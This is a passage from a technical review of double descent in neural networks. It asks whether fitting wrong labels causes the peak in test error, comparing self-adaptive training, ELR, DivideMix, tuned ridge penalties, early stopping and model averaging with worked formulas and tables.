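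Still, these settings can change test error by as much as many of the differences being compared. In 200-epoch ResNet-34 experiments on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, Huang and colleagues got 92.6% accuracy when correction started after epoch 60, but 89.6% when it started after epoch 20 and 88.8% after epoch 100. Raising α from 0.9 to 0.99 cut accuracy to 84.4%. In the ship example, the target would then need 78 updates to favour the other class, giving the network plenty of time to memorise the wrong label. With 80% noise, starting after epoch 40 instead of 60 lowered accuracy by ten percentage points.

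A sweep with the same E and α at every width would show how much of the curve's shape comes from the rule. Starting the correction late at every width might bring back some of the peak, since more of the networks would have memorised wrong labels by then.

The experiment also covers only one dataset, one architecture and one noise rate, and Huang and colleagues did not run either method across widths without added noise. For that case, they rely on Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that double descent may vanish when there is no label noise. That finding holds for the study's ResNets on CIFAR-10, but not for most of its other settings.

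### Why the rival view predicts the same curve

Under self-adaptive training, the networks left the wrong labels unfitted and test error didn't peak. This result is consistent with the noise hypothesis. If test error had still peaked, fitting the wrong labels could not have been the cause. But the result is also consistent with the rival view that the peak comes from barely fitting hard data, because the method doesn't require any network to fit the hard data.

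In the ResNet-34 experiments, standard training reached nearly perfect accuracy on the noisy training labels. Huang and colleagues report in the first version of their paper that accuracy under self-adaptive training levelled off slightly above the share of clean data. They show this for noise rates of 40% and 80%, but not for the networks in the width experiment. If it holds there too, training error on the given labels settles near 15% once a network is reasonably wide. Nakkiran and colleagues count a training set as fitted when the error is at most 10%, so self-adaptive training would have no interpolation threshold on these data, however wide the network, and the effective-complexity account would predict no peak.

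The single-descent curve doesn't separate the two views even if, as a defender of the noise hypothesis might answer, the networks do interpolate the corrected labels. With perfect correction, self-adaptive training would amount to standard training on clean CIFAR-10, where Nakkiran and colleagues had already found that ResNets give a plateau instead of a peak. That result is consistent with both views, since clean CIFAR-10 has fewer wrong labels and is also easier to fit.

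#### Self-adaptive training in linear regression

In their expanded version, Huang and colleagues analyse the method in linear regression, where it alternates between a gradient step on the coefficients and an update of the targets. They prove that the gap between predictions and targets shrinks to zero if the learning rate η is below (1 + α)/(α × the largest squared singular value). So at the threshold the model does end up fitting its targets exactly, but by then they are no longer the original labels.

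The paper doesn't discuss the peak in test error here, but we can work out what happens to it from the equations. Consider a direction with singular value σ, where the labels have a component of size c. Each round multiplies the gap between prediction and target by α(1 − ησ²). With α = 1, which is standard training, the gap barely shrinks when σ is close to zero, and closing it takes a coefficient of c/σ, the huge coefficient that causes the peak. With α = 0.9, the gap shrinks by about a tenth per round even when σ is zero, because the target moves toward the prediction.

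Adding up all the steps, from coefficients of zero and with E = 0, gives a final coefficient of

(1/α) × σc/(σ² + λ), where λ = (1 − α)/(αη).

Apart from the factor 1/α, this is ridge regression with penalty λ. The coefficient goes to zero with σ instead of growing without limit.

The formula is the same whether c comes from label noise or from missing signal. In the missing-features model with 100 samples, 100 of the 1,000 features and no label noise, minimum-norm least squares has infinite expected error. A rough calculation with α = 0.9 and η = 1/400 gives an error of about 1.3 for the self-adaptive updates, or about 2.6 if the labels are kept fixed for the first 40 steps. In this model, self-adaptive training therefore removes most of a peak that label noise did not cause.

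In *Generalization by Recognizing Confusion*, a follow-up to the original paper, Chiu, Wang and Kominers (2020) describe α as controlling where training falls between early stopping and standard training. The targets stay fixed at α = 1, while at α = 0 they immediately become the network's own predictions, so there is no error to correct and training stalls. The regression equations are consistent with this description, since where σ is small, self-adaptive training gives about the same coefficient as standard training stopped after E + 1/(1 − α) steps, or 50 steps for E = 40 and α = 0.9. Early stopping usually flattens the peak in deep networks too, without correcting any labels.

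#### Hard examples with correct labels

Deep networks are not linear regressions, so it matters whether the method also leaves correct labels unfitted in practice. An experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that it does. Besides redrawing labels, they tried three ways of corrupting 40% of the training images themselves:

- replacing the image with random Gaussian noise
- shuffling its pixels in a different order for each image
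- shuffling its pixels in the same order for all the affected images.

The last kind of corruption, shuffling the pixels, destroys no information but makes the images very hard for a convolutional network, which relies on neighbouring pixels belonging together. Standard training fitted nearly all the training images under every kind of corruption. Self-adaptive training again ended with a training accuracy close to the share of clean data, so it must have left most of the shuffled images unfitted even though their labels were correct.

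The same experiment also offers some support for the noise hypothesis. Under standard training, fitting wrong labels lowered accuracy on clean validation images, and stopping early helped. With the three image corruptions, stopping early could hurt accuracy considerably, so fitting the corrupted images apparently did much less harm. So hard examples are not always as damaging as wrong labels. However, shuffled images look nothing like the validation images, so memorising them may hardly affect predictions on ordinary images. The ResNet-34 could also fit the whole training set, so it is a poor guide to networks that can only just do so.

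Chiu and colleagues found that self-adaptive training also fails to fit correct labels when some classes have far fewer examples than others. They call this a necessary consequence of robustness to label noise, because rare classes are "in a sense indistinguishable from label noise". When they trained on completely random labels, the method ended up giving every class about the same probability instead of memorising the labels.

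Self-adaptive training helps a little even when nobody has added label noise. Huang and colleagues report that, on ImageNet with its original labels, it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.8% to 77.2% and a ResNet-101's from 78.2% to 78.7%. They cite annotation errors in ImageNet, which are common, as an explanation. Chiu and colleagues agree that these errors may contribute, but suggest that the method also helps by giving less weight to confusing examples, so that the network learns the main patterns first.

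Self-adaptive training had a similar effect on adversarial training. Huang and colleagues added it to TRADES, an adversarial training algorithm, on CIFAR-10 with its original labels. The robust accuracy of TRADES alone peaked around epoch 75 and then declined. With self-adaptive training, the decline was much smaller and robust accuracy was one to three percentage points higher. This counts as protection from label noise only if one accepts Dong and colleagues' argument that adversarial images carry implicit label noise.

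#### Peaks and low training loss

Liu and Flanigan (2023) offer a more general explanation for missing peaks that also covers this experiment. In *Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, they argue that test error peaks only if the optimiser reaches a sufficiently low training loss. They trained random-feature models on MNIST and got a peak without adding label noise. With the same labels, a lower learning rate made the peak disappear, and training for ten times as long brought it back.

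They cite self-adaptive training as one case in which double descent is absent. Their account easily explains this, because a network trained this way never reaches a low loss on the labels as given. Their own experiments use random-feature models and two-layer networks, so they don't prove that the same thing happens in a ResNet. But they show that a peak can vanish when a procedure doesn't fit the labels closely, even if it corrects none of them.

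### The curve over training time

Huang and colleagues also plotted test error against training time for the ordinary ResNet-18, with the same 15% noise. Error fell, rose and fell again under standard training. With self-adaptive training, it rose slightly at first, because overfitting had begun before epoch 40, while the targets were still fixed. Once the targets began to change, error fell for the rest of training.

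In one respect this is better evidence for the noise hypothesis than the width experiment, because only the treatment of the labels changes at epoch 40. The network, the data and the learning rate stay the same. This is fairly convincing evidence that fitting the given labels made test error rise.

It is less clear that the wrong labels alone caused the double descent, since self-adaptive training starts changing the targets of hard but correctly labelled images at the same time. Another plot in the paper tracks the mislabelled images at 40% noise. Under standard training, the share of these images for which the network predicted the true class rose for a few epochs and then fell to zero. Under self-adaptive training, the network kept predicting the true class. A matching plot for hard, correctly labelled images would show how often the method overrides correct labels.

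### How the claim changed, and what reviewers said

Huang and colleagues made their claim about double descent more cautious as they revised the paper. The first version, from February 2020, had a section called "Vanished double-descent phenomenon" and concluded that the method "casts doubt on" double descent. The NeurIPS version dropped both phrases and said that double descent "may be a result of overfitting of noise" and that a well-designed training process can avoid it. The claim that training can avoid double descent is well supported for the setting they tested, but overfitting of noise is one of at least two explanations for the phenomenon.

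In the expanded version, Huang and colleagues extend the method to learning without labels. They offer "a potential explanation" of double descent in the abstract, but they report the same width experiment as before, with no further datasets, architectures or noise rates.

None of the four conference reviewers of Huang and colleagues questioned the step from the falling curve to the cause of double descent. One listed reducing double descent among the paper's strengths, while noting that they were not an expert on the subject. The reviewers were more concerned with how well the method works in general:

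- One found the choice of E and α poorly explained, and remained unconvinced after the authors' reply that the method was stable across settings. On CIFAR-100 with 40% noise, for example, moving E from 60 to 80 costs about four percentage points.
- Another objected that no theory says when the network's guesses are good enough to replace labels. If the network is too small or the data too complex, this reviewer warned, it could enter a "harmful cycle" of training on its own mistakes.

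Both concerns are relevant to the width experiment, which includes very small networks and uses a different E and α for each width. Standard training did better than self-adaptive training for the smallest networks, which is consistent with the second reviewer's warning.

### Replications

No one seems to have independently replicated the falling curve. Chiu and colleagues combined the method with mixup, which trains on blends of two images, but they ran their comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a single large architecture. Researchers have also usually compared the accuracy of other noise-robust methods, such as ELR and DivideMix, at a fixed network size.

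The code released by Huang and colleagues includes scripts for both curves, so the experiment would not be difficult to repeat. The code can also corrupt the images, which would allow a more informative test. Someone could shuffle the pixels of 40% of the images in one fixed order, leave all the labels unchanged, and train networks of every width with both methods. If standard training produced a peak and self-adaptive training removed it, that peak would have come mostly from correctly labelled images, and the method's success on noisy CIFAR-10 would no longer be evidence that wrong labels cause double descent.

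## Other noise-robust methods, whose test loss can rise again in wide networks

In *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2024) found that test loss could rise again in wide networks trained with early-learning regularisation (ELR) or DivideMix, two of the best-known methods for keeping networks from fitting wrong labels. They call this rise the final ascent, and the first version of their paper was titled *The Final Ascent* (2022). If self-adaptive training gives single descent because it keeps networks from fitting wrong labels, ELR and DivideMix should give a falling curve too.

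Using a noise-robust method therefore doesn't guarantee single descent. But the final ascent in loss, which occurs at large widths, may have a different cause from the peak near the interpolation threshold that the noise hypothesis is about.

### How ELR and DivideMix work

ELR comes from Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*. Like self-adaptive training, it keeps a target t for each image, a running average of the network's predictions p. But it leaves the given labels in the loss and adds a term that rewards the network for agreeing with its own earlier predictions:

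cross-entropy + (λ/n) Σ log(1 − p·t).

Here p·t is the sum over classes of prediction times target. The logarithm becomes very negative when both concentrate on the same class. For example, suppose an image of a ship is labelled "frog", and the prediction and target both give 0.90 to "ship", 0.05 to "frog" and the rest evenly to the other classes. Cross-entropy pushes the network's raw score for "ship" down with a gradient of 0.90. With λ = 3, the setting that Xue and colleagues used, the extra term pushes it up with a gradient of 1.26, so the network keeps predicting "ship". The term relies only on past predictions, so it would equally preserve a wrong prediction when the label is correct.

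DivideMix (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) discards suspicious labels instead. It trains two networks, starting with a few epochs of standard training (10 on CIFAR-10). Wrong labels usually have higher losses at that stage, so the method fits a mixture of two bell curves to the losses and computes the probability w that each image belongs to the low-loss group. If w is at least 0.5, the image keeps its label, blended with the network's prediction in the proportions w and 1 − w. Otherwise, the method replaces the label with the average prediction of both networks. A hard image can lose a correct label this way, because its loss can be high too. Each network trains on the other's division of the images, so that it doesn't reinforce its own mistakes. Both networks also train on blends of pairs of images.

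### When the test loss rises again

Xue and colleagues trained two-layer networks on MNIST, and ResNet-34s and Vision Transformers on CIFAR images. Vision Transformers process an image as a sequence of patches. For symmetric noise, they shuffled the labels of a chosen share of the images, which has nearly the same effect as the all-classes recipe. For asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, they relabelled trucks as cars, birds as aeroplanes and deer as horses, and swapped the labels of cats and dogs.

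The table lists outcomes that they describe for particular settings. All rows except the last use standard training.

| Training data | Loss | Noise | Weight decay | Final ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 images | Squared | 20% symmetric | 0.0005 | No |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 images | Squared | 20% symmetric | 0.001 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, 2,500 images | Cross-entropy | 60% symmetric | 0.001 | Yes |
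| CIFAR-10, 10,000 images | Cross-entropy | 60% symmetric | 0.001 | No |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | Cross-entropy | 40% symmetric | 0.0005 | No |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | Cross-entropy | 30% or 40% asymmetric | 0.0005 | Yes |
| MNIST, 3,000 digits | Squared | 60% symmetric | 0.001 | Yes |
| MNIST, 30,000 digits | Squared | 60% symmetric | 0.001 | No |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images, ELR | Cross-entropy | 40% symmetric | 0.001 | Yes |

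More noise, fewer samples and stronger weight decay make the rise in test loss more likely. The rise also occurred with Vision Transformers on CIFAR-10, where more data again reduced it. Asymmetric noise made the rise much worse on CIFAR-10 but not clearly so on CIFAR-100, where Xue and colleagues moved labels between similar classes less asymmetrically.

The amount of noise per sample alone can't explain when the final ascent occurs. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and the same weight decay, networks trained with squared loss showed a final ascent at 20% noise, while those trained with cross-entropy showed none at 60%. The squared-loss networks also trained for 1,000 epochs instead of 500, so it isn't clear whether the loss function or the training length made the difference.

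With ELR, test loss rose again in wide networks at 40% label noise on the full dataset. With standard training, it did not rise again even at 60% noise on a fifth of the data, where the ratio of noise rate to number of images was 7.5 times as high. DivideMix also produced this final ascent at 60% symmetric noise. Xue and colleagues conclude that robust methods can make the final ascent worse.

ELR may not be the only cause of the final ascent. The ELR networks trained for 120 epochs from a learning rate of 0.02, as in the original ELR paper, while the standard networks trained for 500 epochs from a learning rate of 0.1. The only standard runs on the full dataset at 40% symmetric noise used half the weight decay of the ELR runs, and doubling the weight decay was enough to create a final ascent in another experiment. Standard runs with ELR's schedule and weight decay would show how much ELR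 itself contributes.

Xue and colleagues found a similar effect when they varied density, the share of weights that are trainable, by fixing randomly chosen weights at zero. One experiment used photographs of cars with wrong labels from web searches. At noise rates of about 30% and 70%, an Inception-ResNet had its lowest test loss at an intermediate density. This is some evidence that realistic label noise can also make larger models worse, though density and width are different ways to change a model's size.

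### The part of the variance that comes from noise

To explain the rise, Xue and colleagues add label noise to the linear network that Yang and colleagues had analysed without it. The assumptions are:

- There are d independent Gaussian inputs, each with variance 1/d. The true function is linear, with random coefficients of variance 1.
- The p hidden units have fixed random weights with variance 1/d. Ridge regression with penalty (n/d)λ₀ fits the second layer to n samples.
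- The training labels contain Gaussian noise with variance σ² = (n/d)κ. The test labels are clean.
- n, d and p all go to infinity. The width ratio γ = p/d stays fixed, while the number of samples per input, n/d, also goes to infinity.

The number κ is therefore the noise variance divided by the number of samples per input. Under these assumptions, the part of the variance due to label noise tends to

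(κ/2) × [γ + 2λ₀ + 1 − (γ² + (3λ₀ − 2)γ + 2λ₀² + 3λ₀ + 1) / √(γ² + (2λ₀ − 2)γ + λ₀² + 2λ₀ + 1)].

With λ₀ = 0.05, this part of the variance is about 0.42κ at γ = 0.5, 0.71κ at γ = 1 and 0.98κ at γ = 5, and it keeps rising towards κ as the network gets wider. The rest of the variance rises and then falls, and the squared bias only falls. If κ is large enough, the total variance therefore rises, falls and rises again, and the test loss rises at large widths.

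Real networks showed the same pattern. In *The Final Ascent*, the variance of ResNet-34s on CIFAR-10 rose and then fell as width increased, at noise rates below 50%. At 60% and 80%, it rose and fell as width increased to 128, twice the ordinary width, and then rose again in wider networks.

Noise may also undo the smoothing that Belkin and colleagues credit for the second descent. Xue and colleagues trained small convolutional networks to tell dogs from aeroplanes. For each network, they calculated the most that each layer can stretch its input and multiplied these values together, which gives an upper limit on how sharply the output can change. This limit fell with width when the labels were clean and rose with width at 40% noise. The limit can be far above the actual sharpness, but two other measures, based on how the first layer's parameters moved during training, were consistent with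 this result.

Label noise raises the loss of the networks in the theorem even though they never fit it exactly, so this effect is different from the peak at the interpolation threshold. However many hidden units a network has, its output is a linear function of d inputs, and it has far more than d noisy labels to fit.

The final ascent can also occur without labels. *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2024) reports one in autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input. It appeared when the training data was very noisy, and also when the training and test data came from different distributions. The paper suggests there may be a connection with the label-noise result but doesn't analyse it.

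### Why stronger regularisation makes the rise easier to see

A penalty meant to limit the damage from noise makes the final ascent more pronounced, and the linear model gives a simple explanation.

In each direction of the input space, ridge regression recovers a fraction b = s/(s + λ₀) of the true function, where s measures how strongly the random first layer passes on that direction. The penalty also multiplies the effect of the noise by b. On average, each direction contributes (1 − b)² + κb² to the test loss, where the first term comes from the signal removed by the penalty and the second from the noise that remains.

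The best compromise is b = 1/(1 + κ), which gives a loss of κ/(1 + κ). With κ = 0.64, that is 0.39. But s grows with the number of hidden units, so under a fixed penalty b approaches 1 and the loss approaches κ, or 0.64. Working out the total loss for this κ gives:

| Width ratio γ | No penalty | λ₀ = 0.05 | λ₀ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
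| 5 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Without a penalty, the test loss falls to 0.64 and stays there. With λ₀ = 0.5, it falls to 0.46 and then climbs most of the way back. The penalty never raises the loss at any width in this table. The loss climbs again because the penalty lowers it most at middle widths and less at large ones.

Xue and colleagues' statement that regularisation "exacerbates" the final ascent accurately describes the shape of the curve but is a little misleading about the harm, because the rise comes from using the same penalty at every width. A penalty that grew in proportion to the width could keep b near its best value, consistent with results for ridge penalties tuned for each size.

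Xue and colleagues also simulated networks with 100 inputs and only 50 samples, so a wide enough network could fit every label. With λ = 0.01, the noise part of the variance rose to a peak and then fell to about σ² in very wide networks. With λ = 0.2, it rose throughout to about the same value. The stronger penalty had removed the ordinary peak, so the curve approached σ² from below instead of from above. With only 20 samples, the noise part peaked and fell under either penalty.

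Xue and colleagues regard robust methods as a stronger form of regularisation, which would explain why ELR and DivideMix make the rise more visible. They expect other robust methods to do the same. The analogy is plausible, but they do not derive it. They used the same ELR settings at every width, and a wide network may memorise wrong labels before its running-average targets are strong enough to prevent it. Counting how many wrong labels each network fits would show whether ELR's protection weakens with width.

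### Whether this conflicts with single descent

The falling curve for self-adaptive training and the rising one for ELR come from very different experiments, though both use the full CIFAR-10 training set.

| | Self-adaptive training | ELR |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 |
| Wrong labels | 15% | About 36% (40% shuffled) |
| Training | 4,000 epochs, Adam | 120 epochs, SGD |
| Settings across widths | Adjusted to the width | Fixed |
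| Quantity that falls or rises | Test error | Test loss |

The two studies also tested different ranges of width. Huang and colleagues stopped at 64, the usual width. In the standard-training runs that Xue and colleagues describe, variance began its second rise only beyond a width of 128. A final ascent under self-adaptive training could therefore easily lie outside the range that Huang and colleagues tested.

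Huang and colleagues adjusted settings to the network's width, which could matter just as much. In the linear model, a penalty that adapts to the width can remove the final ascent. If robust training behaves similarly, self-adaptive training with fixed settings might produce a curve that rises where the published one falls.

Xue and colleagues plot both accuracy and loss for the robust methods, but the rise they describe is in the loss. Cross-entropy can rise even while a network makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a network on ten classes always gives its preferred class a probability of 0.90, spreads the rest evenly, and is wrong 10% of the time. Its average loss is about 0.54. If a wider network is wrong only 9% of the time but gives its preferred class 0.99, its loss is about 0.62, because each mistake adds more to the loss. ELR rewards confident agreement with past predictions, so this effect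 could well contribute to the rise under ELR.

Under standard training, accuracy doesn't have to fall in wide networks when labels are noisy. As Wen and colleagues widened a 16-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, its accuracy at the end of training kept improving. Its best accuracy during training stayed about the same, which suggests that extra width mainly reduced the harm from fitting wrong labels.

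So the two results don't conflict. Testing whether the methods themselves differ would require training ResNet-18s with self-adaptive training, ELR and standard training on the same schedule, at 0%, 15% and 40% added label noise. Widths would need to go up to about 256, with roughly 16 times as many parameters as the ordinary network. Each robust method would need to run once with fixed settings and once with settings tuned to the width.

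If ELR's loss rose while its error fell, as in the example above, the results would not conflict. If ELR's error rose but self-adaptive training's did not, even with tuned settings, the choice of robust method would matter. If the rise also appeared without added noise, wrong labels would be an unlikely cause.

The widths where standard training peaks are the most informative for finding what causes the ordinary peak, since none of these outcomes at large width would settle that question. Even there, a flat ELR curve would be ambiguous, because ELR, like self-adaptive training, can leave hard images with correct labels unfitted.

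### Few width curves exist for other robust methods

Very few papers seem to plot test error against width for other noise-robust methods, even in 2025 and 2026. Studies of these methods usually compare accuracy at one network size. The large width sweep in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) covers noisy labels, but with ordinary optimisers. In that sweep, test loss was lower in overparameterised networks than in underparameterised ones.

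The missing curves would be informative because the methods protect a network from wrong labels in different ways. In co-teaching, two networks train together, and each selects the examples with the smallest losses for the other to learn from. Liu, Razavian and colleagues point out that these tend to be easy examples. Co-teaching therefore probably drops many hard images along with the wrong labels, and since either omission could explain a falling curve, the result would be ambiguous here too.

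Robust loss functions penalise confident disagreement with the label less than cross-entropy does. But a network that fits every label, right or wrong, still has the lowest possible loss, as Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) observe in *Robust Training under Label Noise by Over-parameterization*. A robust loss may therefore only delay the fitting of wrong labels. With long enough training, an interpolation threshold could reappear, perhaps with a peak.

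Sparse over-parameterisation looks like the best candidate for testing the noise hypothesis. It gives every training image a set of adjustable numbers, one per class, and trains the network's output plus these numbers to match the label. The numbers start near zero, and gradient descent keeps most of them there because they enter the loss as differences of squares, u² − v². Training can fit a label that follows the general pattern most easily through the network, but it can fit a random wrong label more easily through that image's numbers.

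When 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels were flipped, the network's training accuracy ended near 80%, and when 40% were flipped, it ended near 60%. The share of labels it left unfitted was therefore roughly the share that had been flipped. With no added noise, its training accuracy reached nearly 100%, so at that network size the method fit almost all the hard images in clean CIFAR-10, in contrast to how self-adaptive training treated shuffled images with correct labels.

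This would make it useful on CIFAR-100, where standard training gives a peak even without added noise, and where about 6% or more of the labels may be wrong. The extra numbers show which labels the network has left unfitted, and people could check a sample of those images. If the unfitted labels were mostly wrong and the peak disappeared, that would be good evidence for the noise hypothesis. If the peak remained while the network fitted nearly all the correct labels, wrong labels could not be its main cause.

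## Removing the peak without correcting labels

Unlike ELR, DivideMix and self-adaptive training, which treat some labels as suspect, three older techniques treat every label as correct: penalising large parameters, stopping training early, and averaging the predictions of several models. All three can remove the peak in test error. The first two also keep a model from fitting its training labels closely, so, as with self-adaptive training, their success does not show whether fitting the wrong labels caused the peak. Averaging is more informative, because if all the models have fitted the wrong labels, their average has too.

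### A ridge penalty tuned for each model size

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, prove that a ridge penalty removes the peak in certain linear models if its strength λ takes its best value at every size. (Preetum Nakkiran is also the first author of *Deep Double Descent*, a separate paper.) Their theorem has these conditions:

- Each input has D independent Gaussian features of equal variance. The label is a linear function of all D features plus Gaussian noise, whose variance s is the same for every example.
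- A model of size p uses p random combinations of the D features. This is nearly the same as the missing-features model.
- Ridge regression fits n samples, using the λ that gives the lowest expected test error for that p.

Under these conditions, expected test error never rises as p grows. This holds for every true linear function and for any n, D and noise level, not just in the limit of large samples and models.

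The proof compares the singular values of the data at successive sizes, but a shorter argument also explains the result. With the best λ, ridge regression is the best predictor that is linear in the training labels, given its features. A model with one more feature could give it zero weight and do equally well, so the best larger model can't be worse.

If the true function has squared norm 1, the best penalty works out as

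λ = D − p + Ds.

The formula in the paper has an extra factor of D/p, apparently an algebra error that doesn't affect the theorem. Each missing feature adds 1 to the best penalty and label noise adds Ds, so missing signal and noise affect the penalty in the same way.

With 100 samples, D = 1,000 available features and no label noise, the unpenalised model had an error of 22.4 at 95 features. The best penalty at that point is 905, which reduces the error to about 0.99 by a standard large-sample approximation. With the penalty tuned, the error falls gradually from 1 with no features to 0.90 with all 1,000. A tuned penalty can therefore remove a peak that label noise did not cause.

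However, the tuned penalty removes the peak by letting the model fit the labels only slightly. Raising one training label by 1 raises the model's prediction for that example by 0.95 on average without a penalty, but by only about 0.09 with the best penalty. On a noisy dataset, the penalty could therefore work by stopping the model from fitting the noise, as the noise hypothesis would predict, and the shape of the curve can't rule this out.

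#### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee depends on the noise being equally strong everywhere. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues prove a matching theorem for growing sample size, then give a counterexample with uneven noise. In 98% of cases the first of two features is active and the label is exactly 1. In the other 2% the second feature is active and the label is +20 or −20 at random. Even with the best penalty for each sample size, the expected error rises from below 8.157 with one sample to above 8.179 with two.

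The difference is tiny, and it concerns adding data rather than enlarging the model. But wrong class labels are also gross errors in a minority of examples, so the theorem may not cover them.

#### Tuned penalties in networks

One experiment also tested tuned penalties on images, using networks with a random, fixed first layer trained on 500 images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in ten classes. Test error showed double descent when the penalty was too weak and fell throughout when it was well chosen.

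The other experiment used the five-layer CNN on CIFAR-100, chosen because test error peaks there even without added label noise. Networks of each width were trained for a million steps with data augmentation, at several strengths of weight decay. Test error showed double descent with little or no weight decay, but was "largely monotonic" when each width had its best weight decay.

That last curve takes the lowest test error at each width from several curves, each with a fixed weight decay. No single weight decay was best at every width, so the training procedure changes along the combined curve. Stronger weight decay moves the interpolation threshold to wider networks, so each of the original curves could peak at a different width while the combined curve still fell. Nakkiran and colleagues still found a peak at a fixed weight decay for the same kind of CNN on CIFAR-10 with label noise.

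A little weight decay can even raise test error. When Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise and varied only the weight decay, from 0 to 0.1, the results resembled those from varying width. Presumably a moderate penalty lowers a wide network's effective complexity just enough to return it to the interpolation threshold.

The CIFAR-100 result shows that tuned weight decay can remove a peak that appears without added label noise. Errors in the original labels could still have contributed to the peak, since about 6% or more of CIFAR-100's labels may be wrong.

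### Early stopping

Early stopping usually removes the peak too. Nakkiran and colleagues found this for CNNs trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% label noise and for translation Transformers trained without added noise.

One explanation is that a network whose training is stopped early never fits its training set, so its effective complexity stays below the number of samples and it never enters the critical region. In linear regression, likewise, early stopping barely fits the directions that cause the peak. Like ridge, early stopping limits the fitting of everything that is hard to fit, whether the labels are right or wrong.

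They cannot explain the one exception, ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100 with the original labels, and they call the behaviour of early stopping an important open question.

One possibility is that early stopping made little difference there. Test error showed no double descent over training time in this setting. If it was still falling or level late in training, the best stopping point would come after the network had already fitted most of its labels. If the best point instead came well before interpolation, the effective-complexity account would have predicted no peak, and the peak would also be hard to explain with a noise hypothesis based on fitting every wrong label. Reporting the training error at each stopping point would show which explanation is right.

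### Averaging models that fit every label

Suppose several networks train on the same noisy labels from different random starting weights, and all of them fit every label. Each network gives every training image's label the highest probability, so the average of their probabilities does too, and it therefore also fits every wrong label.

If the test error of the networks' averaged predictions has no peak, then fitting the wrong labels isn't enough to produce one. The peak in the individual networks' error must come from where their predictions disagree. For squared error, the error of an average of K models is exactly the error they all share plus 1/K of the error due to disagreement.

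The setting of the ridge theorem gives an example that we can work out. Each model now fits its own random combinations of features by minimum-norm least squares, without a penalty, and all the models use the same 100 samples. For p comfortably above n, the average over infinitely many such models equals the minimum-norm fit that uses all D features. The average still fits every label, and the random choices favour no direction outside those that the training inputs span, so everything else cancels. With D = 1,000 and no label noise, the errors are as follows:

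| Features used (p) | One model | One model, best ridge penalty | Average of 20 | Average of infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.23 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 95 | 22.4 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 0.90 |
| 105 | 23.3 | 0.99 | 2.02 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 1.71 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The test error of an infinite ensemble has no peak and is flat beyond the interpolation threshold. Averaging 20 models still leaves a visible peak, even though the peak comes entirely from disagreement between models. A peak that remains in a small ensemble is therefore weak evidence that the models share the error.

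At 105 features, label noise with variance 0.25 adds 6.25 to the clean test error of a single model but only 0.03 to that of the infinite average, even though both fit every noisy label exactly.

Averaging models trained on different samples, known as bagging, can also remove the peak. In the random-feature model of Adlam and Pennington, it removes the divergence at the threshold, as averaging over initial weights does. In practice the samples come from a single dataset, so they overlap and the models' errors cancel less completely.

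### Averages of trained networks and trees

Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019) provide the clearest case in which every ensemble member interpolates, in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*. They trained five-layer networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 MNIST images reduced to ten numbers each. They define the threshold as the smallest network size at which training reaches the lowest possible loss, normally zero, so every network beyond it fits essentially every label.

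Geiger and colleagues found that individual networks had a sharp peak in test error at the threshold. When they averaged the outputs of 20 networks with different starting weights, test error was nearly flat from the threshold onwards, much like the last column of the table. They conclude that the best use of a given amount of computing power is to average several networks of intermediate size, just beyond the threshold.

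This experiment also counts against the strong version of the noise hypothesis, that a peak requires wrong labels. The experiment used no added label noise, and at MNIST's audited error rate only about 15 of the 10,000 labels would be wrong. Yet the fitted curve for single networks levels off at a test error of 5.4%, because ten numbers are not enough to identify every digit. The networks at the threshold therefore had to memorise hundreds of correct labels that they could not have predicted, far more than the number of wrong labels.

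In random forests, averaging trees produces the second descent. Cheng and Spiegel repeated the MNIST experiment of Belkin and colleagues, first growing a single decision tree until it fitted all 10,000 training labels and then adding up to 19 more trees of the same size. They trained every tree on the full sample. Test loss peaked around the point where one tree fitted all the labels, then dropped sharply as they added more trees. The same happened when every training label was random, but the peak was more pronounced.

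#### Convolutional networks with the same wrong labels

Nakkiran and colleagues gave each of the five networks in their voting experiment its own draw of label noise, so the vote could cancel some wrong labels. Cheng and Spiegel avoided this by using the same corrupted labels for every network. They redrew 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels, which made about 9,000 wrong, then trained five-layer CNNs and averaged the class probabilities of up to 64 networks per width.

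Test error on clean labels rose between widths 8 and 10 for single networks. The rise shrank as more networks were averaged, and with 32 or 64 networks the error fell across all the widths tested.

The ensemble members had almost certainly fitted the wrong labels, but this is not quite documented. In the paper's main experiment, training loss approached zero at the threshold and stayed there for wider networks. Cheng and Spiegel don't give the training loss for the large ensembles, which come from an earlier set of runs with a different type of normalisation but the same number of training steps. If these networks also interpolated, their results are the best evidence from image classifiers that fitting wrong labels does not by itself cause a peak.

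With entirely random labels, averaging 16 networks reduced the peak in test loss but didn't remove it, perhaps because 16 is too few. If each network were confident in an independent random class, no network would predict a given class on about 19% (0.9^16) of test images, and cross-entropy penalises this heavily when that class is the label.

#### MultiSWAG

The best-known result on averaging and double descent is from Wilson and Izmailov's *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020). Bayesian prediction averages a network's predictions over all settings of its weights, weighting each setting by how plausible it is given the training data and a prior. Wilson and Izmailov argue that with a reasonable prior, this average should only improve as the model becomes more flexible.

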